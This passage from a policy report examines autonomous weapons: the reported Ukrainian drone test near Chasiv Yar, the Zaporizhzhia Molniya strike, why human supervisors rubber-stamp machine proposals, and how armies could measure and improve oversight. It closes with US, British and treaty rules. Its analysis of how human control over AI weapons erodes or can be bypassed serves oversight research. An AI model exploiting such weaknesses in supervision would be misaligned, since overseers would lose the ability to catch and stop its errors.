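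Both countries also have openly experimental programmes. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Russia spent months testing self-targeting with the V2U, a loitering munition in combat use since February 2025. It also reports that Fedorov said Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea.

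### The test near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026 New Scientist, citing the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, reported that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers without human direction in a test two years earlier. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. Ten quadcopters went into a "Terminator mode", cut their communications and used on-board software to find and attack targets. *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that they killed at least two soldiers.

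AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that there was no connection and no video, and that everything these drones found in the area would die. If he was right, nobody could have supervised the drones once they began their search. The crew's last judgement about who was there would have come before that, and nobody could have accepted a Russian soldier's surrender afterwards.

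The missing video also makes the claim hard to check, because establishing what the quadcopters hit and how many people died would have required another source, such as a reconnaissance drone. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest in persuading people that such drones work.

Small Wars Journal notes that Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test and officially fields no system that selects and attacks targets without human involvement. The Tom's Hardware article repeats the claim about 2024 in the same sentence as Fedorov's account of the Crimean tests, but the wording leaves it unclear whether he was the source for both. If he was, a former defence minister has backed up Kokhanovskyy.

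If the test happened as he described it, a small group of cheap quadcopters could already attack people autonomously in 2024, before last-mile autonomy had spread widely. But Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that his company had not repeated the test. A single trial with ten drones shows that somebody was willing to remove human approval once, but it doesn't show that an army has got used to doing without it.

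### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 about six Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. They were Molniyas, a mass-produced type that resembles a small model aeroplane. One failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

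The New York Times published an investigation of the strike on 24 August. It relied on Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators who had examined wreckage from this drone and others. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by an independent Russian news outlet, sets out their evidence:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas through which an operator could control them.
- None of the group was transmitting radio signals.
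- Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software.
- The computer's files were unencrypted. They included images of the terrain for navigation, and code that, the experts said, showed what kinds of object the drone had learned to attack.

Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other drones that had survived largely intact, and the reporters photographed the computer inside each. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the computers were its modules. The newspaper's article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

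Missing antennas are good evidence that no pilot was flying the drone, but they don't prove that it chose a target. A cruise missile can fly to a fixed point and compare the ground with stored pictures without choosing anything. The claim that the Molniya chose its target depends mostly on its code, which Ukrainian experts read and interpreted. They inferred that the drone was aiming for propane tanks because its software could recognise them and the crew had sent it to a petrol station. It crashed before it got there, so nobody saw which object it would have hit.

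Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone targeted autonomously, according to Outlook India. Ukraine has an obvious interest in publicising a Russian atrocity, although that doesn't make its evidence false. If Ukraine released the files from the drone's computer, outside specialists could check the most important part of the account.

Accounts also differ on how much of the targeting was left to the software. Hindustan Times reports that the operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target. Meduza and The Insider report that they sent it to a specific petrol station, where the drone would pick out something like a propane tank. If the crew had already selected the station's tanks as a group, their order was closer to "those four tanks by the bridge" than to "any tank in the valley", and the American directive might class the drone as semi-autonomous. If the software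 could have attacked any matching object it detected on the way, the drone was an autonomous weapon under both definitions. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

The three people died because the drone flew into a building after people had sent it into a city to attack a petrol station, not because the software mistook them for propane tanks. Approving the petrol station as a target in advance would have changed nothing, since the crew evidently wanted to hit it. A pilot with live video might have steered over the building. This case is therefore stronger evidence of what an army loses when nobody can correct a drone in flight than of what happens when software chooses targets badly.

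Tom's Hardware reports that Zaporizhzhia's defenders have since put up about 240 miles of anti-drone netting and propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition software.

### Did trust in the machine play a part?

Automation complacency requires a supervisor who could have watched the machine more closely. The Zaporizhzhia drone had no supervisor after launch, because its builders chose to leave out the antenna a supervisor would have needed. Jamming may only partly explain that choice, since Russia also had drones controlled by cable, and the petrol station may have been within their reach. Russia had been testing AI-guided Molniyas in the area since May, so it may have wanted to find out whether they worked.

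There is little direct evidence about operators' trust. Honchar, the drone specialist who described having more drones than operators, also warned that operators' skills deteriorate as they trust the machine more. He had worked with software that classifies tanks, trenches and roads, and said that analysis that once took 40 hours now takes seconds. His warning matches Bainbridge's prediction, but it is one practitioner's impression, and he gave no measurements.

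The Cipher Brief raises a similar worry about Avengers, a Ukrainian program that searches video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 Russian targets a week. People still check the targets, but the article warns that exhausted analysts may approve them without really looking. The number alone doesn't show whether this happens, because 25 people working 40 hours a week could spend five minutes on each of the 12,000 targets.

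Last-mile autonomy might offer a better test. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам знаходить і знищує ціль* (2026) reports that soldiers will decide whether to use automatic guidance for each mission. If pilots switch it on only when jamming threatens the link, they are using it to solve a communications problem. If they also use it when the video is clear, and stop watching once the drone has locked on, they are probably doing so partly because they trust it or want to save effort. Researchers could use flight logs to tell these cases apart, unless the drone never returns and the link fails before it can send any data.

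That loss of information could encourage complacency among commanders, even where no operator is left. When a drone attacks beyond the reach of its link, killing the wrong people looks the same to its crew as hitting a military truck, because the drone doesn't come back in either case. The Zaporizhzhia investigators learned a good deal from wreckage, and another drone can film the result, so Castellanos-Jankiewicz goes too far in arguing that nobody can verify what such drones saw or attacked, even afterwards. But the wreckage usually lies in enemy territory, so the army that launched the drone may learn of its mistakes later than anyone else.

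## What keeps human supervision effective?

Training and displays can help a crew stop a drone's attack only if the crew has a link to the drone. Most armed systems still let somebody approve or stop an attack, and an army can help that person catch errors in several ways.

Researchers have mostly tested these remedies on medical staff, programmers and volunteers rather than soldiers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four had experts doing tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine used online marketplace workers with no stake in the task. A remedy that makes bored participants concentrate may therefore do less for an officer who already takes the job seriously. But the radiologists described earlier were also experts, and wrong advice still badly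 reduced their accuracy.

### Training with a machine that fails

Operators who have only seen a machine work correctly don't know what its mistakes look like. An instructor at the ammunition depot could show the gun's operator 40 recorded alerts, a few of them wrong, such as one that labelled a sentry returning in fog as an intruder. After each alert, the instructor would point out any evidence that contradicted the label. On some nights the operator would also identify figures with the software switched off, to keep up the skill she needs to judge its output.

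*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations for doctors that include deliberately wrong AI advice, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that supervisors' training include cases where the AI is known to be wrong. Both recommendations are expert opinion. The closest test is Skitka's study, in which students who learned about automation errors followed fewer of an automated aid's wrong instructions but missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce.

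Warning people costs less than training them. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which participants classified tissue samples for a fictitious disease with help from a biased AI. It concludes that warnings reduced how much of the bias participants picked up. Such experiments can't show whether a warning still works after the machine has been right for months.

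Knowing the underlying task also seems to help. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback cut student radiographers' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%. This fits the rough estimate from the West Point results that skill at recognising aircraft mattered more than resistance to bad advice.

CSET recommends qualification standards for users and suggests that users may need to requalify as systems change. It contrasts this with Tesla's recall of two million cars in December 2023, after regulators found that its driver-assistance software did too little to keep drivers engaged. Tesla sent a software update with more alerts and written notes, but no training or test, and regulators opened a new investigation the following April. Keeping users qualified would be harder with weapons that continue to learn after an army fields them. In *Human–Machine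 Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) argues that operators of these weapons would need additional training to keep an accurate idea of what the system does.

Training takes operators away from their posts. It can also teach them to reject too many correct alerts if, for example, half the alerts in training are wrong but only one in 200 is wrong in service.

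### Showing the operator more

A display could mark each alert as high, medium or low certainty so that the operator can focus on the doubtful ones. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) cites research in which ranked categories like these helped people judge when to use a model, but warns that the format matters and success is not guaranteed. Software can also mark a wrong alert as high certainty, which draws the operator's attention away from the errors she most needs to find.

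Explaining an automated system's recommendations does not reliably prevent over-reliance on them. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the system's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. It also cites evidence that explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a medical review, reports that explanations sometimes increased trust in wrong advice.

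Suppose the depot software explains the label "armed intruder" by highlighting a long object in the figure's hands. The highlight shows the operator what the software responded to and may make her trust the label more, even though the object could be a shovel. A map showing that a patrol is due at that gate would be more useful, because she could check the label against it in a couple of seconds.

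Operators' opinion of a display is a poor guide to whether it works. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty work with no visible sign of failure. They were often highly confident when they missed the faults. They missed them because they ran generic checks that couldn't expose the faults or misread the evidence that did.

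Without raw sensor data to check the software against, an operator can't detect most of its errors. But reading that data takes time, and a remote weapon has to transmit it. Too much information can also cause accidents. CSET recounts how Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot shut off and a flurry of warnings made it very hard for the pilots to recognise that the plane had stalled. Puscas warns that dashboards meant to explain an AI system add complexity, which can weaken human control.

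CSET's second recommendation is to keep designs consistent and tell experienced users about any departure. Its example is the Boeing 737 Max, which had new software that could move the aircraft's controls. Boeing did not explain the software well to pilots, and 346 people died in two crashes.

### Judging before the advice appears

An operator who sees the label "armed intruder" first may look only for evidence that confirms it. The depot could instead show her the camera image, make her record what she sees, and only then reveal the software's label. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, because it forces a person to think before accepting an answer.

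*AI Watchdog* reports that forcing functions reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But in a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent, three forcing functions failed, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In the simulated drone strikes described earlier, participants identified each image before they got the robot's advice, and they still changed their answer in most disagreements. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so it can't show whether committing to an answer helped a little.

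The measure also uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. An army might therefore reserve them for the least reversible decisions, such as attacks on buildings, or apply them to one proposal in ten. An operator who has only ten seconds to veto a proposal would hardly have time for them.

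### Workload and manual practice

The 1993 flight simulation suggests that people miss failures mainly when other work competes for their attention, so an army can help keep supervision effective by limiting how much each person has to judge. If a proper check takes 4 minutes and a reviewer can spend 48 minutes of each hour checking, she can check 12 proposals an hour. The software should hold back any more than that or send them to someone else.

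The limit should apply to the number of proposals each reviewer handles, not to the percentage she approves. If a machine is right more than 90% of the time, a rule that nobody may approve more than 90% of its proposals would force reviewers to refuse some correct ones.

No published experiment seems to have tested workload limits in a targeting cell, so the case for them rests on indirect evidence and expert judgement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* asserts that approval becomes rubber-stamping when people must process too much. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) says supervision also fails when reviewers can't see the underlying data or work in a culture that rewards speed, neither of which a workload limit would fix. Under a limit, either more proposals wait or the army pays for more reviewers.

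Briefly returning an automated task to manual control can help people monitor the automation afterwards. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had people monitor an automated engine display while doing other tasks, then had some of them do the engine task by hand for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, those people caught significantly more of its failures than people who had never taken over. Ten minutes of manual work in a simulator takes few resources, and doing it regularly should also slow the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

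However, switching between modes can confuse people. The Patriot crews who killed an F/A-18 pilot in 2003 had an improvised arrangement in which an order to get ready had the same effect as an order to fire. An army that hands work back to operators should do so at announced times, outside engagements, and with a display that makes the current mode obvious.

### Accountability for checking

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that students showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect the size of the bias.

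What an army holds operators accountable for strongly affects how they supervise. If the depot punishes its operator for every intruder who gets in but never reviews which alerts she approved or refused, she has good reason to approve them all. If it punishes her only for shooting people on her own side, she has good reason to refuse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding the machine should not harm an operator's career, even where managers measure output. Whatever the outcome, a commander could ask the operator which evidence she opened and why she decided as she did.

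Such records are also a form of workplace surveillance, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out, and managers may use them to rate staff. An operator who expects to be rated this way might open every file without reading it. CSET's third recommendation is that organisations regularly review whether their policies still fit their technology and priorities, which would include checking what behaviour their staff records reward. Its comparison of Patriot and Aegis suggests that such policies can matter a great deal, though CSET accepts that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident.

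### Limits set before launch

All these remedies require somebody to be alert at the right moment. Limits on a weapon's target type, area, duration and number of attacks still apply when the operator is asleep or the link fails. Puscas describes three broad kinds of control that diplomats and researchers have discussed: limits on the weapon itself, limits on where it operates, and supervision while it runs.

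Limits on area and duration reduce how many harmless things the weapon meets. Suppose two civilian vehicles an hour enter each square kilometre of a valley, and a drone's software mistakes 1% of them for military trucks. A drone that searches one square kilometre for an hour will, on average, meet two civilian vehicles and make 0.02 wrong attacks. Several drones with the same software, searching ten square kilometres for six hours, will meet 120 and make 1.2 wrong attacks.

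Limiting the types of target a weapon can attack can remove classes of error, since a weapon that attacks only large radars won't hit a farmer. Limiting the number of attacks caps the damage from a fault. The faulty weapon described earlier makes ten wrong attacks before its crew can stop it. It would make only three if it had to wait for new permission after the third.

The case for these limits rests on reasoning rather than experiments with weapons. The limits cause an army to miss some genuine targets, and they are based on what the commander believed before launch. If refugees enter the valley after ten minutes, a one-hour limit still allows the weapon to attack them for the remaining 50 minutes. Puscas argues that operators still need to be able to intervene when circumstances undermine the plan. A limit on area also works only if the weapon can determine its position, which jamming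 of satellite navigation can prevent.

### Certifying the weapon in advance

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot whose Tomahawk research was discussed earlier, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) that people are too error-prone at the moment of attack for their control to mean much. She says governments should require "meaningful human certification" instead.

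One of her two main examples is from 1994, when American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. One controller on a radar plane knew about the helicopters, but the controller on the same plane who was talking to the pilots did not. The other example is from 1999, when an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, and the reviewers had not caught the wrong coordinates.

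Cummings proposes two-stage certification. Senior people would first certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. Engineers would then have to prove that the weapon can identify that target, and respond to unexpected events, significantly better than people in similar circumstances. She thinks the Tomahawk already meets this standard against fixed, well-mapped targets such as bridges. She would also end American weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

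The embassy bombing is an awkward example for her because the people who picked the target had far more time than a pilot does and still chose wrongly, at the stage where she considers human control most meaningful. A certified missile would have hit the embassy precisely. She acknowledges that such mistakes happen but says it is at least clear who was responsible.

Her critics mainly reply that no test can cover every battlefield, and she concedes much of this. In 2019 she wrote that engineers "do not know how to test these systems for possible errors". She showed an image-recognition program misidentifying a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in unusual poses, such as a bus on its side, and noted that such poses are common on battlefields. Ukraine's trial of guidance modules in September 2026 showed that software has improved since then, though only on a test range.

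The number of possible conditions is a serious obstacle to testing. Ten target types, five kinds of weather, four kinds of terrain and three levels of jamming make 600 combinations, so running 300 trials of each would take 180,000 trials. Simulation makes this practical, but the results are only as good as the simulation. An enemy will also look for conditions that nobody tested.

Certification on Cummings's terms would therefore rule out most weapons that attack moving targets until testing improves. She ends the article, as printed in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), by accepting that the technology for changing environments is not ready and calling meaningful human control "illusory". The first point weakens the second, because until a weapon passes certification, an army that wants to attack moving targets still needs people to judge them. The army would also have to measure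 how well those people judge targets to find out whether a weapon does better.

### Measuring the supervisor

Airport X-ray screeners rarely see a real bomb, so many airports insert recorded images of weapons into pictures of real luggage, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. Screeners see threat images more often and learn each time whether they caught the fake, and the method produces a record of how many they miss.

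An army could do the same in exercises by mixing known errors into ordinary proposals. It would record three things:

- the catch rate for the inserted errors;
- false refusals, which are correct proposals that she rejects;
- decision time, including how much it varies.

Some of the errors should be targets that the software misses, because a supervisor who is good at rejecting wrong alerts may still overlook what the software never flagged.

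A team that catches all 60 inserted errors could still be missing one error in 20. If its true miss rate were 5%, its chance of catching all 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 5%. To get the bound down to 1%, the team would have to catch about 300 errors without a miss. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they wouldn't be if all 60 were versions of the same sentry in the same fog.

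The bound also holds only for conditions like those of the test. An army has to repeat the exercise in the last hours of a night shift, with the usual number of proposals and the usual radio traffic. It should also let the machine be right for a long time before it makes errors, because an air-defence crew may go months without seeing one. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that the mammography experiment described earlier began with only ten correct suggestions to establish the software's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

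Errors must be rare in the test too, because people miss a larger share of the things they rarely find. One reason, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, is that they look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. A test with many errors would therefore overstate the share that people catch in service. But if only 1% of proposals are wrong, a test with 60 errors needs 6,000 proposals, or 500 hours of work at 12 an hour.

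The army could instead insert errors permanently into daily work, as airports do, so that the test and the job have the same error rate. This is riskier with weapons than with luggage, because the software would have to block any approval of a fake target before the weapon fired, and an operator might dismiss a real warning as another test.

### Catching errors and refusing correct attacks

A supervisor can stop every wrong attack by refusing every attack, so her catch rate means little without her rate of false refusals. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for signs of trouble among harmless variation. Her ability to tell them apart is separate from how suspicious she must be before she refuses.

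The table uses invented figures for one supervisor who sees 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong. Her eyesight, skill and evidence are the same in every row.

| How readily she refuses | Wrong attacks stopped | Wrong attacks approved | Correct attacks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when sure | 24 (48%) | 26 | 19 (2%) |
| When doubtful | 38 (76%) | 12 | 95 (10%) |
| At any hint of trouble | 44 (88%) | 6 | 190 (20%) |

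If she moves from the first row to the second, she stops 14 more wrong attacks but refuses 76 more correct ones, or about 5 for each extra error caught. Moving from the second row to the third raises that to about 16. The best row depends on the targets. If they are buildings that will still be there tomorrow, a false refusal delays the attack by a day, and the third row looks reasonable. But 190 false refusals would be disastrous if the targets were missiles heading for a ship.

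Urging the supervisor to be careful moves her down the table: she stops more wrong attacks but also refuses more correct ones. Better training or a sharper camera could improve the trade-off itself, for example by letting her stop 76% of wrong attacks while refusing only 2% of correct ones. An army that records only the share of wrong attacks stopped can't tell whether the trade-off has improved or she has just become more cautious.

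### When there isn't enough time

A supervisor has to notice an alert, find evidence, decide and send her answer. Suppose these steps take the depot operator 2, 15, 1 and 1 seconds, 19 in all, and the gun fires after a 10-second countdown. A better screen that cut the search to 8 seconds would still leave her answer 2 seconds late.

Design cannot remove some delays. Cummings puts the lag between seeing a problem and acting on it at about half a second, even for someone paying perfect attention, so a tank's active protection system that must react within 300 milliseconds will always act before a person can. An interface also cannot help if getting the only evidence that could expose an error requires a telephone call, if jamming has cut the link, or if ten missiles leave two seconds for each decision. In these cases an army can approve the defence beforehand within set limits, detect the threat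 earlier or keep the weapon switched off.

Decision times from exercises would show where the problem arises, provided the army doesn't rely on the average. Suppose the depot operator takes 8 seconds on average but needs more than 10 for one alert in five. If the weapon fires unless she vetoes within ten seconds, it will fire before she has decided in a fifth of cases. Those are likely to be the hardest cases, in which the software is also more likely to be wrong.

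## Do laws and military rules stop the shift?

No current rule seems to require an army to measure how many errors its supervisors catch. In judging the existing rules, it helps to ask whether they require a person to approve each attack and whether they would reveal that the approval was nominal. A rule that requires approval can stop the depot commander from switching the gun from firing only when an operator approves to firing unless an operator objects, but it can't stop operators from approving alerts they no longer check.

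### The American directive

Under Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense must design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. In a 2018 white paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of one weapon. Deciding where, when and why to use a weapon can count as judgement. A commander who sends drones into a valley for an hour to attack any tank they find may therefore comply with the directive.

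The directive does require such a weapon to finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get more input from an operator. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Its controls must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Such controls might have helped the Patriot officer in 2003 whose order to ready the launchers caused a missile to fire.

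An autonomous weapon also needs a senior review unless it is exempt. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development, and a similar group of three must approve it again before fielding. If later changes to its software, targets or intended surroundings take it outside what the officials approved, it needs a new review. The table shows how these tests apply to some examples.

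| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Depot gun that can fire only with consent | No | It is semi-autonomous and has no autonomous mode |
| The same gun with a veto mode added | Yes | The exemption for supervised defence covers attacks on equipment, and this gun shoots people |
| Supervised ship's gun that shoots at missiles | No | It defends a crewed ship against an urgent attack |
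| Drone with last-mile autonomy only | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Drone that hunts tanks in an area | Yes | It is autonomous and is not defending anything |

The directive therefore covers a formal change, because adding an autonomous mode to a semi-autonomous weapon triggers a review. But the exemptions cover many of the weapons that depend most on an attentive supervisor. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* describes the Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026. The Bullfrog automatically detects and tracks drones and aims a firearm at them. When defending a manned base against a sudden drone attack, it would probably be exempt from senior review, whether a person fires it or can only veto its shots.

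Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's requirements for testing, training and controls. The directive also calls for monitoring after fielding, to show when a change in the weapon or its surroundings requires new tests. This monitoring could easily miss an operator who has stopped checking, because neither the weapon nor its surroundings have changed.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. According to ETO AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, the Pentagon must tell Congress's defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration, but can put details in a classified annex. Outsiders know little about how often officials use the review. According to a Congressional Research Service report cited by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, no weapon was known to have gone through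 it by 2019.

### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June, President Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. By early December, the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version. It could have issued one without publishing it, although a separate law requires it to tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days.

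The president's memorandum requires the updated directive to respect the chain of command and fit a policy of adopting AI faster and removing "unnecessary barriers" to its use. AI systems must also be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. An operator's veto could satisfy that definition, and arguably a commander's power to ground a drone fleet after a bad strike could too. The memorandum doesn't require anyone to approve individual attacks.

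It makes commanders accountable, but only for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. Responsibility for a mistaken strike depends on other rules, including the directive's requirement that people who authorise or operate these weapons use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

American targeting doctrine also leaves room for the shift. According to NDTV, the doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026, predicts that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That statement describes current practice, so it doesn't contradict the doctrine's prediction.

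### Anthropic's refusal

A supplier can also try to limit how a military uses its software. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law.

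The June memorandum makes such refusals riskier for suppliers. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, and that many people see this as a response to Anthropic. The memorandum itself is a little less direct. It prohibits arrangements that let a company block, disable or degrade AI that troops depend on. It also orders agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year.

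A contract could require human approval of each attack, which the directive doesn't. But the supplier would have trouble enforcing that requirement without access to military records, and would need even more access to tell whether operators were checking what they approved. The Pentagon could also buy from a competitor that set fewer conditions.

### Britain and other allies

British defence officials are considering lifting the requirement that people always choose targets, according to a Financial Times report that Semafor summarised in June 2026. That report describes internal discussions and doesn't establish that the government has changed its policy.

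The published British policy was already looser than that requirement suggests. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry accepted that this could mean watching a weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. If setting limits is enough to satisfy the policy, Britain could stop requiring a person to approve each attack without changing the policy's wording.

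Semafor also reports that other NATO countries are debating whether to relax similar constraints. But the alliance is divided, and in 2026 Belgium joined six other countries in proposing treaty negotiations that the United States opposed.

In February 2023, the United States offered its allies a set of commitments called the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 governments have endorsed it. These governments agree that they should train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is unusual in addressing the operator's judgement as well as the machine. But it isn't legally binding, and it doesn't require governments to approve each attack or to test whether the training works. Skitka's results give reason to doubt that the training would reduce errors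 of omission.

### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In April 2026 the chair of the convention's expert group summarised the duties that states might accept. According to JURIST, states would keep autonomous weapons under a responsible chain of command, ensure that people can anticipate and control their effects, and confine them to a defined perimeter. The weapons could not significantly change their own mission, and people would have to be able to deactivate them in time. None of these duties requires a person to approve each attack, and the ability to deactivate a weapon in time is at most a veto.

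Amanda Musco Eklund, a researcher at Umeå University, collected other wordings from the debate, including "sufficient time for deliberation". That wording would rule out some nominal approval, such as approval given within a ten-second countdown, but an operator with ten minutes could still approve an attack without looking at the evidence.

The experts were still divided in September. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that diplomats doubted whether countries would agree. The experts did adopt a report, but Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, calls it heavily watered down in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. An earlier draft included a duty to reduce automation bias, but it is unclear from public accounts whether the September report kept that duty.

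Governments then had to decide at a conference in November whether to start negotiating a treaty. By Løvold's account, a clear majority backed a legally binding protocol by 2028. Delegates repeatedly weakened the text to win over Russia and the United States, including by changing "protocol" to "instrument". At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the draft still committed governments to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

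According to the Turkish broadcaster A News, the expert group now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. The group could recommend a binding protocol, but a single country could then block it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible.

### Arguments over a treaty

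Supporters of a treaty want rules before autonomous weapons become too common to restrict. In a statement quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, the ICRC argues that people must keep control over the use of force and that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable in a way that a bullet isn't. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. In October, 163 states had supported a UN resolution that called for negotiating an instrument, but they could still disagree about its timing and legal force.

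The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Russia and the United States have long argued that the existing law of armed conflict covers autonomous weapons. The American memorandum adds that AI can make attacks more precise and spare civilians, and that competitors are adopting it with little regard for human oversight. WFTV's report attributes the resistance to a wish to develop such weapons with fewer restrictions. That may be the motive, but it doesn't refute the argument about precision. If a weapon's users can show that in war it attacks fewer civilians than a tired crew would, the weapon is hard to reject on humanitarian grounds alone.

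Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. An officer who gives only nominal approval, accepting a name without opening the file when she had time to open it, may break this rule. But what is feasible depends partly on how many targets she must review, which her commander decides. The rule also doesn't require armies to record or measure the checking.

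The ICRC's proposed treaty would go further for some weapons. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrict the rest. The ICRC counts a weapon as autonomous if it fires unless an operator vetoes it, so the depot gun could shoot at people only if an operator approved. A ship could still use a supervised gun against missiles. The treaty would not by itself prevent the depot operator from approving every alert without looking, and it would not cover software that only proposes targets.

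Løvold wants states to pursue a treaty outside the convention, where Russia and the United States would have no veto. Governments banned anti-personnel mines that way in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither Russia nor the United States joined, but such a treaty could still restrain its members. However, fear of an opponent can also lead members to abandon a ban. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

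### Can a complacent operator commit a war crime?

Criminal law could in theory punish operators who approve attacks carelessly. In *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, Coco (2023) explains why it often wouldn't. He imagines a drone whose software mistakes a civilian car for an enemy military vehicle. The operator approves the attack or, if she can only veto it, lets it proceed.

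The International Criminal Court can generally convict someone only if she acted with intent and knowledge. For the crime of attacking civilians, she must have intended civilians to be the target. An operator who believed the software's label did not know the people in the car were civilians, so she did not intend to attack civilians. An honest mistake protects her even if it was unreasonable, though judges may doubt her honesty if it was wildly unreasonable. If the Patriot crew in 2003 had shot down an airliner they honestly believed was a missile, the same reasoning would probably have protected them.

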